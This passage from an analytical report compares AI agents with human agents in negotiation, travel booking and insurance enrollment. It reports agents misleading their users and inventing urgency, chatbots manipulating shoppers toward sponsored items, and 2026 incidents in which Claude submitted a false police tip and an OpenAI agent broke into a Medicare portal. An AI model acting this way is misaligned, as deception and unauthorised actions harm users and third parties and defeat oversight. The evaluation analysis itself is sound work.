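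Participants did not seem to notice which model they had. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, but 28 people are too few to rule out that a fair number of them could tell. People were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer a bundle with a better lamp to one that cost $5 less.

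Home sellers may have the same difficulty, because each sells a given home only once and never sees the price that more effort would have brought. Bernheim and Meer gave a draft of their results to Stanford's housing office in late 2006, and it circulated among homeowners. The share of sellers using agents fell from 59.5 percent in 2006 to 28.6 percent in 2007. Other things may have changed that year, but the drop suggests that many sellers had not known what their agents were costing them. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how hard an agent bargained, whether the agent is a person or a program.

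The effect of the user's instructions is less clear. In Project Deal, people who told Claude to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that in an experiment by Imas and colleagues, results varied more when people wrote prompts for AI agents to negotiate for them than when people negotiated with each other. The two findings are compatible because prompts can differ in many ways besides aggressiveness. An evaluator who writes a single careful prompt may therefore overstate what the average user would get.

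### Users who take part, and what agents give away

Sellers normally talk to their estate agent during a negotiation, whereas in most tests an AI agent gets written instructions and then works alone. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran the same negotiations both ways. They did 11,200 runs across eight models and seven games, including a used-car sale. Another language model played the user, who could give guidance at the start, answer questions and reject the final deal.

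Agents with a user present obtained 13.7 percent more on average than agents without one. The gain was 35.8 percent in a simple game about the price of one item but only 1.4 percent in the car sale, and two games about dividing up several kinds of item showed no clear gain. The gain came from what the user contributed. Agents gained nothing when the user replied only with neutral phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half as much when the user took part only at the start.

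The agents also sometimes mistreated their own users, which a test without users could not have revealed. In 14.3 percent of games, an agent misreported the negotiation to its user, claimed to have done something it had not, or invented urgency to pressure the user. In one case, an agent told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. An estate agent who wants a quick sale might say something similar, but the AI agent had no commission to gain. This conduct was unrelated to how much the agent won for the user, so a score based on price would not detect it. Misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled when a user was present.

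Pan and colleagues used a language model to identify the misconduct, so the exact rates are uncertain. The agent also learned the user's limits from its instructions when it worked alone but by asking when a user was present, which may explain some of the difference in results between the two versions.

An agent can also weaken its client's position without saying anything false or breaking an instruction. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones in 720 conversations with a seller's agent. In half of them, they gave the shopping agent a confidential budget between $50 and $500. In the other half, they gave it only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights, written to suggest one of the same amounts. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

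The estimate rose by $1.00 on average for every $1 increase in the intended amount with the descriptions, but by only $0.21 with the confidential budgets. The agent given a description had no number to reveal, but it asked the questions that such a customer would ask. Deleting the personal details from the conversations barely helped, and the estimate still rose by $0.93.

These results probably overstate how much a real seller could learn. The researchers chose the amount each description was meant to suggest, so the second model was partly recovering a stereotype, and a real consultant might not fit it and might refuse to spend more than $60 on headphones. The seller's side also did not use the estimates to raise its prices. Still, a home buyer who tells an AI agent about their job and family should expect some of it to show in the agent's questions. A human agent could give away just as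 much, but nobody has run the same experiment on human agents.

### Changing who gets the money

Levitt and Syverson's comparison is easier to run on AI agents than on people, because an evaluator can give an agent the same home and the same buyers many times and change only who benefits. In one version, a client owns the home and the company running the agent earns 3 percent of the price. In another, the company owns the home and keeps the proceeds. In a third, the company earns a flat fee for each completed sale, so it gains nothing from a higher price. The instructions would otherwise be identical.

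The task should include a decision about whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one, because this is where the interests of estate agents and their clients conflict most. The house-price game that Shah and colleagues used has a single buyer, so it can't show whether an agent accepts the first decent offer. The evaluator could write a week-by-week schedule of offers and calculate in advance when a well-advised seller would accept.

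In the example of the $400,000 offer from the start of this section, waiting a week is worth $3,260 to the seller. If the agent accepts at once in 30 of 100 runs when the company owns the home and in 70 of 100 when a client does, the extra 40 acceptances cost the average client about $1,300. The other 30 are errors of competence, because the agent makes them even when all the money goes to the company.

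*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models from several providers under a common prompt, while *Choose Your Agent* (2026) keeps the model the same but has it advise the user, comment on the user's own proposals or negotiate alone. An evaluator could vary the model or its role along with the owner. If the agent only advises, selling too early might be less likely because the client makes the final decision, or the agent might talk the client into it, as an estate agent can.

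Licensed estate agents could provide the professional baseline by working through the same schedules for real money. Half would receive 1.5 percent of any gain from waiting and the other half nearly all of it, and both groups would be charged the same amount for each extra week of work. Homeowners deciding for themselves would provide the user-alone baseline. Graders should also check what each adviser told the client about the chance of a better offer, because a client who hears that other buyers are unlikely will agree to sell today and may be happy with the price.

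## Travel booking: commissions, changes and cancellations

A travel agent has a conflict of interest over which seller to recommend, because the sellers pay the agent, whereas an estate agent's conflict is over how long to hold out for a better price. For decades, airlines paid travel agents a commission on every ticket and paid some a bonus for volume. Airlines also owned the computer systems that agents used to look up flights.

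### Flights at the top of the screen

In the early 1980s, travel agents looked up available flights by typing a route and date into a reservation system. The airline that owned the system usually listed its own flights first, and GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) found that this led agents to shift bookings from other airlines to the system's owner. United's system, Apollo, and American's, Sabre, together handled 70 percent of the domestic airline revenue that travel agents booked.

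Federal rules banned biased displays in airline computerized reservation systems from November 1984. Rezendes (1988), in *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry*, gave Congress estimates of the extra revenue airlines earned from owning these systems. The owners estimated this at 9 to 24 percent before the ban and 9 to 15 percent after it. The Department of Transportation estimated 12 to 40 percent after the ban and attributed it to a "halo effect", the goodwill between an agency and the airline that supplied its computers.

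The estimates are too far apart to show how much the ban achieved, but even the owners' figures suggest that correcting the order of the list removed only part of the advantage. An evaluator who checks only that an AI agent lists flights in a neutral order could likewise miss most of the agent's steering. Disputes about the order also continued. The Federal Register (1997) describes a complaint that Apollo had changed its display of certain flights in a way that benefited United and US Airways and misled travel agents.

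These figures measure airline revenue, not how many passengers ended up with a worse trip. A passenger who leaves at 9:00 on United instead of 9:10 on American loses nothing, but one who changes planes in Denver because the nonstop flight was on the second screen loses several hours.

### Bonuses for volume

Most large airlines paid the same percentage in ordinary commissions, so agents had little reason to prefer one airline, but bonuses called overrides gave them one. Airlines paid overrides to agencies that met a sales target, and under one agreement an agency that passed the target earned a higher rate on all its sales for the period, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on Travel Agent Commission Overrides* (1999).

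Suppose an airline pays an override of 1 percent on all sales if an agency sells $1,000,000 of its tickets in a quarter, and 2 percent if it sells $1,100,000. An agency that has sold $1,099,700 is due $10,997. If it sells one more $300 ticket, it is due $22,000. That ticket earns the agency an extra $11,003, plus an ordinary commission of $24 at the 8 percent rate of the time. A $300 ticket on another airline earns only the $24.

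The size of the conflict therefore depended on the date and on how close the agency was to its target, and a client could see neither. A tester who visited just after the agency had met its target might have found it impartial. The company behind an AI agent could have similar contracts and change the agent's instructions at the end of a quarter, so evaluators should repeat steering tests at different times of year.

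Many agencies admitted that overrides affected their bookings. In a 1998 survey by the trade paper *Travel Weekly*, which the inspector general cites, 52 percent of agencies had received overrides the year before, and 69 percent of those, or about 36 percent of all agencies, usually or sometimes booked a particular airline to earn them. Most of the nine large agencies that GAO interviewed for a 1996 report estimated that customers left the choice of airline to the agent about a quarter of the time, and that overrides then tended to break ties.

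Overrides did passengers little direct harm if they only broke ties between equally good flights, but agencies could also buy software that put the preferred airline's flights first or hid the others. An employee could then truthfully tell a customer that a flight was the only one on the screen. The inspector general found no direct evidence that agencies had misled clients, but investigators had little chance of finding any. Of the ten airlines they asked for their agreements, four gave partial information and six gave none. Every agency they asked refused.

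European regulators acted mainly on the harm to competitors, and a case of that kind does not require counting the passengers who got bad advice. After complaints from Virgin Atlantic, the European Commission fined British Airways €6.8 million over its incentives for travel agents. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice Dismisses British Airways' Appeal* records that the fine stood.

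Travel agents' pay later became more like a fee for advice. GAO's *Domestic Aviation* (1999) reports that about 40 percent of agencies had begun charging $10 to $50 to process a ticket as airlines cut commissions. Airlines stopped paying basic commissions on domestic tickets in 2002 but kept the overrides, so a travel agent today may collect both a fee from the client and a bonus from the airline.

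These investigations show that travel agents had a motive to steer clients and that many did, but they do not measure how often agents missed a cheaper fare or broke a client's conditions. GAO's investigators posed as customers with tax returns whose correct results were known, whereas the inspector general's staff interviewed people and reviewed documents. The professional baseline for travel is therefore much weaker than the one for tax.

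### The same trip with two messages

An evaluator can control an AI agent's incentives, which the inspector general could not do with travel agents. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) uses this control to test whether a language model that sells travel for commission persuades customers to accept trips they would otherwise turn down. The whole test is simulated, including the customers.

The test uses a small invented market of hotels, airlines and travelers. Each traveler has a budget and places a dollar value on each package. A seller, played by the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, is told to maximize commission. It recommends a package and writes a message about it. The traveler then considers that package twice, once with the seller's message and once with a plain template that gives the price, the commission rate and any extras.

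A second language model plays the traveler. It reads each message and scores how well the trip seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, how risky the purchase seems and how urgent it feels. A fixed formula, not the model, makes the decision. At the main settings, the traveler accepts if

value − price + budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency) ≥ required gain

The formula also caps the message's effect at 5 percent of the budget in either direction, but no message reached that cap at these settings.

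For example, a traveler with a budget of $2,000 values a package at $1,960. It costs $1,900, and the traveler wants a gain of at least $100. On the facts alone the gain is $60, so the traveler should decline. Suppose the plain template scores 0 for fit and 0.9 for trust, which adds $27. The total is then $87, and the traveler still declines. The seller's message leaves the package unchanged but raises the fit score to 0.7, which adds another $42. The total is now $129, so the traveler accepts.

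Liu ran 143 such pairs, all chosen because the traveler was close to accepting or declining. With Qwen2.5-14B as the traveler, the seller's message turned 12 refusals into acceptances and one acceptance into a refusal, a net increase of 11 acceptances, or 7.69 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B as the traveler, five decisions changed, all from refusal to acceptance, an increase of 3.50 points.

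The statistical test, an exact McNemar test, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If the seller's message made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. Thirteen changes would then split 12 to 1 or more unevenly only 0.3 percent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the Qwen result. Five changes would all go the same way 6.25 percent of the time, so the 3.50-point effect was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A later run with 270 pairs and a wider range of travelers found a significant effect of 2.96 points, from eight changes in the same direction, but Liu added that run after seeing the first result.

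The main limit is that no person made these decisions. Language models supplied the travelers' impressions, and Liu chose the weights that turn those impressions into purchases, so a different formula would give a different effect. Liu says the results are not evidence about real customers of a booking site. Even in the simulation, the 7.69-point effect applies to travelers who were nearly undecided. Travelers who love a package or can't afford it will decide the same way whatever the message.

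The plain template also states the commission rate, so some of the difference may come from travelers reacting to that disclosure rather than to the sales language. Because the package is the same in both versions, the test can't detect a seller that recommends the wrong package. That kind of steering was probably more important for human agents, since the airlines' screens and the agencies' software worked by changing which flights a customer heard about.

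### Persuasion of real shoppers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested real people choosing e-books rather than trips. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each picked one book from a catalog of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Since these were no better or worse than the others on average, people would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time without promotion, and anything above that is the effect of promotion.

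Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether the shop had promoted any books and, if so, which. For each person, the researchers calculated what share of the books they named were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero. The last column of the table gives the average.

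| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

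The rise from 22.4 to 61.2 percent comes from the instruction to persuade, not from the conversation itself. A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did not do significantly better than the search page. The test shows what models can do when a company tells them to sell, but not how often shopping assistants receive such instructions.

The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by giving the alternatives less attention. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and attached warnings or reservations to unsponsored books much more often. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these reservations. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the reservations caused the choice. But it suggests that an evaluator should read what a travel-booking agent writes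 about the flights it doesn't recommend.

In 1999 the inspector general recommended disclosure as a simple way to protect travelers from overrides. In this experiment, labels lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with a true reduction of up to about 12 points, but even that would have left nearly half the participants with a sponsored book.

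When offered a dollar in place of their book, participants the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. The share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. A booking site that measured steering by complaints or cancelled orders would therefore detect little of it.

The experiment compared the chatbot with a search page that people used on their own. It shows that a chatbot with a sales target can leave people more exposed to promotion than shopping alone, but not whether the chatbot is worse than a human with the same target.

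Finding out would require another group of participants who chat with human sellers working from the same catalog and earning a commission on sponsored books. If the sellers got 45 percent of customers to choose a sponsored book, the chatbot, at 61.2 percent, would be clearly worse than the professional the customer might have used. If they got 65 percent, the chatbot would be no worse than a service people already accept. A group of sellers on a flat fee would show how much of the effect came from the commission. With about 400 participants per group, as in the original experiment, and a median session of 11 minutes, each human group would take about 73 hours of sellers' time, which is affordable.

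Salvi and colleagues' method would suit travel well if the sponsored option were made clearly worse for the traveler. Every book in their study cost $10 or less, so steering someone from one novel to another cost them almost nothing. With flights, an evaluator could make the sponsored option $80 more expensive or three hours longer, then measure how much extra money and time travelers spend because of the steering. Travelers might also be harder to persuade than book buyers. A family that has to land by noon will probably reject an afternoon flight however warmly a chatbot describes it.

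### Planning a trip and changing one

Planning a trip means finding flights and hotels that suit the traveler, while servicing it means changing, cancelling or refunding what the traveler has already bought. A planning mistake does little harm if the traveler checks the itinerary before paying, but a servicing mistake can lose something the traveler already has, such as a valid ticket or the right to a refund.

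The order of the steps matters in servicing too. If an agent cancels the family's original seats before securing new ones, the new ones may no longer be available. Suppose one agent rebooks 80 of 100 families and leaves the other 20 with their existing options, while a second rebooks 85 but leaves five with no seats. Many families would prefer the first agent even though the second has a higher success rate.

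Most travel benchmarks test planning. Liu lists TravelPlanner, TripCraft, TripScore and TravelBench among those that score a single AI planner's work, either against known itineraries or with another model as judge. The planner cannot earn a commission in any of them.

The airline tasks in τ-bench, a test that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, cover servicing. A simulated customer asks for a flight change, a seat change or a refund, and the AI agent talks to the customer and uses tools to search flights and modify bookings. The evaluator controls the airline's records, so seats don't disappear during a test.

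In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent does the job of the airline's customer-service staff and has to follow the airline's policies. When a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the correct response is to refuse. An agent working for the traveler would look for another way to get the money back, or at least explain what the traveler could ask for. A high score on τ-bench is therefore stronger evidence that an agent could replace airline customer-service staff than that it could replace a travel agent.

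According to Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks also have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton now offers a version with only the other 26.

With so many faulty tasks, a score is hard to interpret. The best agents on Princeton's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, scored 56 percent, passing 28 of 50 tasks. Since 24 of the 50 were faulty, an agent's true success rate on the 26 sound tasks could have been anywhere from 15 percent, if it passed all the faulty tasks and only 4 sound ones, to 100 percent, though neither extreme is likely.

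The faults would also affect a human baseline. A travel agent who did every task correctly but was marked wrong under the answer keys on all 24 faulty ones would score 52 percent, below the best AI agents. Having experienced people do the tasks before publication would be a good way to find such faults, since an expert's disagreement with the answer key is a reason to check it.

In December 2025, Princeton removed the results of one type of agent from the leaderboard because its worked examples included questions from the test. The newest models listed date from August 2025, so the remaining scores are mainly of historical interest.

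OpenAI's o4-mini scored 56 percent at a total cost of $11.36, or about 23 cents a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 percent in its best run, which cost $180.49, or $3.61 a task. Even $3.61 is well below the $10 to $50 that travel agencies charged to process a ticket in the late 1990s, so cost is unlikely to be what stops people from using an AI agent to change a flight.

Princeton also ranks agents on the original tasks by reliability, including how consistently they perform and how well their confidence predicts success. The most accurate agent, at 58.8 percent, ranks third, mainly because its confidence predicted its success less well. This matters more in servicing than in planning because an agent that can tell when it is likely to fail can pass the case to a person before it cancels anything.

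### When the airline refuses the agent

An AI agent can't change a ticket if the airline refuses to deal with AI agents. United's ban on them took effect in November 2026. According to Schlappig, it applies to AI assistants and AI-enabled browsers that search for, buy or manage United's products, even if the passenger supervises and approves each action. Human supervision, the usual remedy for an unreliable agent, therefore doesn't make the booking acceptable to United.

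*AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that one of United's legal objections is based on Federal Aviation Administration rules, which require passengers to make certain statements at check-in that they can't delegate to software. That could justify barring agents from check-in, but hardly from searching for flights. Cross also reports a commercial motive, which is that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers.

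Airlines have resisted intermediaries before. In 1984 Continental stopped paying the fees that one airline-owned reservation system charged for bookings. It lost so much revenue that it gave in after six weeks. Southwest held out, letting agents see its flights in the systems but not book them there directly. Rezendes thought this worked only because Southwest offered cheap flights on routes that other airlines did not serve. By 1999, airlines were also selling some discount fares only on their own websites, so travel agencies could not offer them.

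Travel agents have never had complete access either, so an evaluator should count the fares they can't sell as well as the airlines that AI agents can't use. The history gives some support to Andrew Jordan of Travelport, who told Mills that airlines' limits on AI traffic would be temporary. But Continental gave in because travel agents controlled so many sales, and AI agents may not yet control enough to have the same effect. Travelport connects airlines to travel sellers, so it stands to gain if Jordan is right.

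Access can change which option is best. In the invented example of 100 families with a cancelled flight, the AI agent got 70 of them to the wedding and a parent's phone calls got 60. Suppose that a fifth of the families hold tickets on airlines that bar AI agents:

families the agent gets there = 80 × 70% = 56

The agent now does worse than the phone. If it reports the block at once, the other 20 families can still call the airline, and 12 of them will get there, bringing the total to 68. The damage is greater if the agent makes a booking that the airline later cancels. According to Cross, United has reserved the right to do this. A family that learns of the cancellation at the airport may have no time to call anyone.

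A test on a copy of an airline's website would miss all of this. Evaluators should report the agent's success rate on airlines that allow it alongside the share of real trips on which it is allowed to act. They should also check that each ticket is still valid on the day of travel, not just that a confirmation arrived. To test an airline that bars AI agents, they would need the airline's permission or a simulated site, since a live test without permission would break its terms.

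### Agents that belong to the seller

Booking companies don't have to block outside AI agents if they can persuade travelers to use theirs. Liu reports that Booking, Trip.com and Expedia now advise travelers through conversational AI agents. Hotels and airlines pay these companies commissions at different rates, so the companies earn more when their agents recommend the options with the highest commissions. A traveler may have to choose between an independent agent that airlines block and a booking company's agent that can complete any booking but whose owner has a financial reason to steer the traveler's choice.

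An outside evaluator usually can't see the commissions, just as the inspector general couldn't see the override agreements, but the evaluator can still measure the traveler's loss. The evaluator would first search widely for the cheapest trip that meets the traveler's conditions, then ask the company's agent for a recommendation. If the cheapest suitable trip costs $640 and the agent recommends one at $710, the traveler loses $70, whether the cause is commission, poor search or a missing airline. To separate the causes, the evaluator would need the company's help to vary the commissions.

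The test should also cover changes and cancellations, because an airline's own agent has a conflict of interest there even though it sells only that airline's flights. When an airline cancels a flight and the passenger declines the replacement, a cash refund costs the airline more than a voucher that the passenger may never use. A tester could report that the airline cancelled a $900 booking and ask about the options without mentioning refunds. The evaluator would record whether the agent offers the cash, offers only the voucher, or mentions the cash only after the tester declines the voucher.

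Testers would ask the airline's telephone staff, travel agents and an independent AI agent the same question. As a baseline, travelers would look for the answer on the airline's website without help. Travel agents might not do best, because an agency can lose its commission or bonus when a client takes a refund.

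## Unauthorised actions: who detects them and who pays

Some American health insurance brokers have enrolled people in plans without asking them. These brokers work in the marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act created for people who buy their own insurance. More than 19 million people had marketplace plans in February 2026, according to GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026). CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, also runs the federal marketplace, which serves 30 states. The other 20 states run their own.

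### Brokers who enrolled people without asking

Insurers often pay brokers $20 or more a month for each person enrolled, as GAO's John Dicken explains in *Health Insurance Marketplace Agents' Scams and the Efforts to Prevent Them* (2026). At $20 a month, a broker who secretly enrolls 100 people collects $24,000 a year.

Most enrollments in the federal marketplace go through private websites where a broker fills in the application. The broker can type in a name and date of birth, tick a box confirming the person's consent, and open that person's full record, including their income and the last four digits of their Social Security number. Dishonest brokers used basic details like these to enroll people, or to switch them to a new plan and take over the commission. In one recent criminal case, Dicken says, the culprits used the identities of thousands of people, many of them homeless or on low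 incomes, and changed their plans frequently to earn more.

Some victims would never have seen a bill, because federal tax credits can cover the whole premium. CMS sent its notices to the contact details on the application, some of which appeared to be fake or to belong to a broker. People found out when they went to a doctor and learned their plan had changed, or when the IRS asked them to account for the tax credits. By then they might have lost access to their usual doctor or owed the government money.

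The table shows how many consumer complaints CMS confirmed each year. The Becker's article *Unauthorized ACA enrollment, plan change complaints up fourfold since 2023* gives the totals.

| Year | Unauthorised enrollments | Unauthorised plan switches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48,787 | 17,761 | 66,548 |
| 2024 | 170,880 | 87,544 | 258,424 |
| 2025 | 270,521 | 29,083 | 299,604 |

Only people who noticed could complain, so the true numbers are probably higher. GAO separately found at least 160,000 applications for 2024 with likely unauthorised changes. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Obamacare enrollment fraud*, GAO's Seto Bagdoyan has described the agency's work as looking for indicators of potential fraud, not measuring how much there is.

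### Why a licence and a consent rule were not enough

Federal rules already required every broker to hold a state licence and to document each client's consent. The licence checks worked reasonably well. Every week, CMS compared brokers' licence numbers with a national database and removed brokers who could not confirm a valid licence. But a licence shows only that a broker met the state's requirements, not that a client agreed to a particular plan.

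The consent rule was weaker because CMS mostly relied on the broker's word. It did not routinely review the documents, and two of the organizations GAO interviewed said brokers could easily forge them.

From July 2024, CMS allowed a broker who was not already attached to a client's enrollment to change it only after a three-way call with the client and the marketplace's call center. In October, it extended this requirement to new applications without a verifiable Social Security number or immigration document. In 2025, confirmed complaints about plan switches fell by two-thirds, while those about new enrollments rose by 58 percent.

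One explanation is that the July control worked and dishonest brokers turned to new enrollments, where a stolen Social Security number would still get them past the October control. The evidence is only suggestive, because a complaint received in 2025 may concern a plan from 2024. The calls were also easy to get around. The call center checked identity with details like name, address and date of birth, and CMS officials told GAO that people had posed as the client. Brokers also got applications through for two people GAO had invented.

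GAO found stronger controls in the three state marketplaces it examined. California, Georgia and New Mexico send the client a one-time passcode, which a new broker needs before acting for them. California also accepts a three-way call instead. Officials from two of the three states said that unauthorised enrollments and switches were not a significant problem in their states. GAO did not establish that the passcodes were the reason, and the three states may differ from the rest of the country in other ways.

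A passcode helps because the confirmation comes from the client. It would protect much less against an AI agent that can read the client's email or text messages, because the agent could fetch the code and enter it. To prevent this, the client would have to confirm on a device or account that the agent can't access.

GAO recommended that CMS verify consent, let only a client's own broker see the client's records, notify clients of brokers' actions, and periodically check whether these controls work. The health department, which includes CMS, agreed and said it was preparing a passcode requirement.

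Disciplining brokers had little effect in the meantime. In October 2024, CMS suspended about 850 brokers on suspicion of unauthorised enrollments or switches, then reinstated them. It told GAO in May 2025 that it had reinstated them to follow its legal procedures better. NABIP, a trade association for brokers, blames a small number of rogue actors. This is plausible because CMS found that some brokers' logins were used to submit more than 800 enrollments in a day, and a single login at that pace would reach 300,000 in about a year. If a few brokers caused most of the harm, an average across all 96,000 registered brokers is a poor guide to the one a client is likely to meet.

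### The duties of a human agent

A broker who enrolls a stranger breaches an agent's legal duties by acting without authority and hiding it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency also requires human agents to follow lawful instructions, take reasonable care and put the principal's interests first.

Several institutions enforce these duties. A state can revoke a licence, and a professional body can discipline its members. A client can sue for the loss, and a court can also make the agent give up the commission. Many professionals carry liability insurance, which pays for careless mistakes but generally not for fraud.

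Nearly all penalties and remedies for unauthorised actions depend on someone noticing the action, and many bring the client no money. The government keeps the penalties it collects from tax preparers, and most financial advisers with a new misconduct record still work in the industry a year later.

Where the system works, though, the client has someone to claim against. Suppose the family with the cancelled flight tells a travel agent to spend no more than $300 extra, and the travel agent books seats that cost $900 extra. If the airline didn't know about the limit and reasonably believed the travel agent had permission, the family probably has to pay for the seats. They can then claim the $600 overspend from the travel agent, whose insurer may pay it.

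### The same mistake by an AI agent

If an AI agent makes that booking, the family is in a weaker position. The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the duties of an agent don't apply to the software. The airline can argue that the family is bound as though a parent had clicked the wrong button. To recover the $600, the family needs a claim against the company that provides the AI agent.

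The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

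Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

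The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would help the family if an airline's AI agent misled them about a refund. It might count against them if their own agent overspent. Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot because it had chosen to use it, and the airline could argue that the family likewise chose to use their agent. The family could fairly reply that they neither built the agent nor could inspect it, but that is a reason to make the provider pay rather than the airline.

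A California law in force since January 2026 would help the family with a claim against the provider. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The family would still have to show that the provider was legally at fault.

The provider's terms may also limit what a parent can recover. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 cap the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Under this cap, a parent who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, or 40 percent of the $600, and a parent on a free plan could recover at most $100, or 17 percent. Consumer law overrides such caps in some places.

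The family's bank may not help either. American rules limit what customers lose to unauthorised debit card transfers, but they don't cover transfers by someone the customer gave the card to, until the customer tells the bank to stop that person's transfers. The rules refer to people, so it is uncertain how they apply to software, but a bank could argue that giving card details to an AI agent is the same as giving a person the card.

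Some insurance policies now cover AI failures, while others may exclude them. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover companies whose AI tools perform badly. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Both changes affect the family only indirectly, because this kind of insurance pays when the insured company is liable to someone.

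### Permission from the website

An AI agent can follow its user's instructions and still act without authority if the website it uses has not permitted its access. Pattison and colleagues report that in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI agent's access to Amazon's website, the court's preliminary injunction points towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform. They argue instead that users should ordinarily be able to delegate any access they have, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms.

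*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to compare these positions. If platforms can block any agent, users and AI companies invest too little in making agents work well. If users can send any agent, AI companies invest too little in safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu propose a compromise in which platforms must admit agents that meet a set standard. Among other conditions, the user must have given explicit permission and be able to withdraw it, and someone must be able to audit what the agent did.

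Their model supports the logic of the compromise, but its simulations use illustrative numbers, so they aren't evidence of how well certification would work. The marketplace brokers show how it could fail. They also had a kind of certificate, and the rules required explicit permission and records, but hardly anyone checked the permission before the broker acted. A certificate for AI agents would need to include a check on individual actions, at least those that are expensive or hard to undo.

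### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

AI companies disclosed a series of unauthorised actions by their agents in 2026. These cases show how long such actions can go unnoticed. They happened in the companies' own tests, training and internal work, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents overstep on tasks for consumers.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw, getting around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The form was for sending Philadelphia police tips about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks to carry out on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had the form, and it submitted an invented sighting. Anthropic says the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

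*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logins, purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. An evaluator who checked only for broken rules might have counted no violation. A human assistant has to interpret instructions reasonably, and so would be expected to work out that nobody wanted a false report to the police. Evaluators should therefore count an action as unauthorised if the principal clearly would not have permitted it, even if no instruction mentioned it.

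In OpenAI's best-known case, an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or patients' records.

The table's dates for the police tip come from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Its dates for the portal come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

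| | False police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | July 18 | June 19 |
| Company found out | September 28 (72 days later) | By August 12 (up to 54 days later) |
| Company told those affected | October 7 (9 days later) | September 10 (at least 29 days later) |
| Total delay | 81 days | 83 days |

The total delays are almost the same, but Anthropic took longer to find the problem and OpenAI took longer to report it. A single figure for the delay would hide this difference, which affects the remedy. Better monitoring would have helped most in Anthropic's case, while a disclosure deadline would have helped more in OpenAI's.

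The affected organisations were poor at detecting unauthorised actions. The Philadelphia police system's email about the tip went to spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them. OpenAI reported the breach to an Australian government inbox for public cybersecurity tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable", and Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

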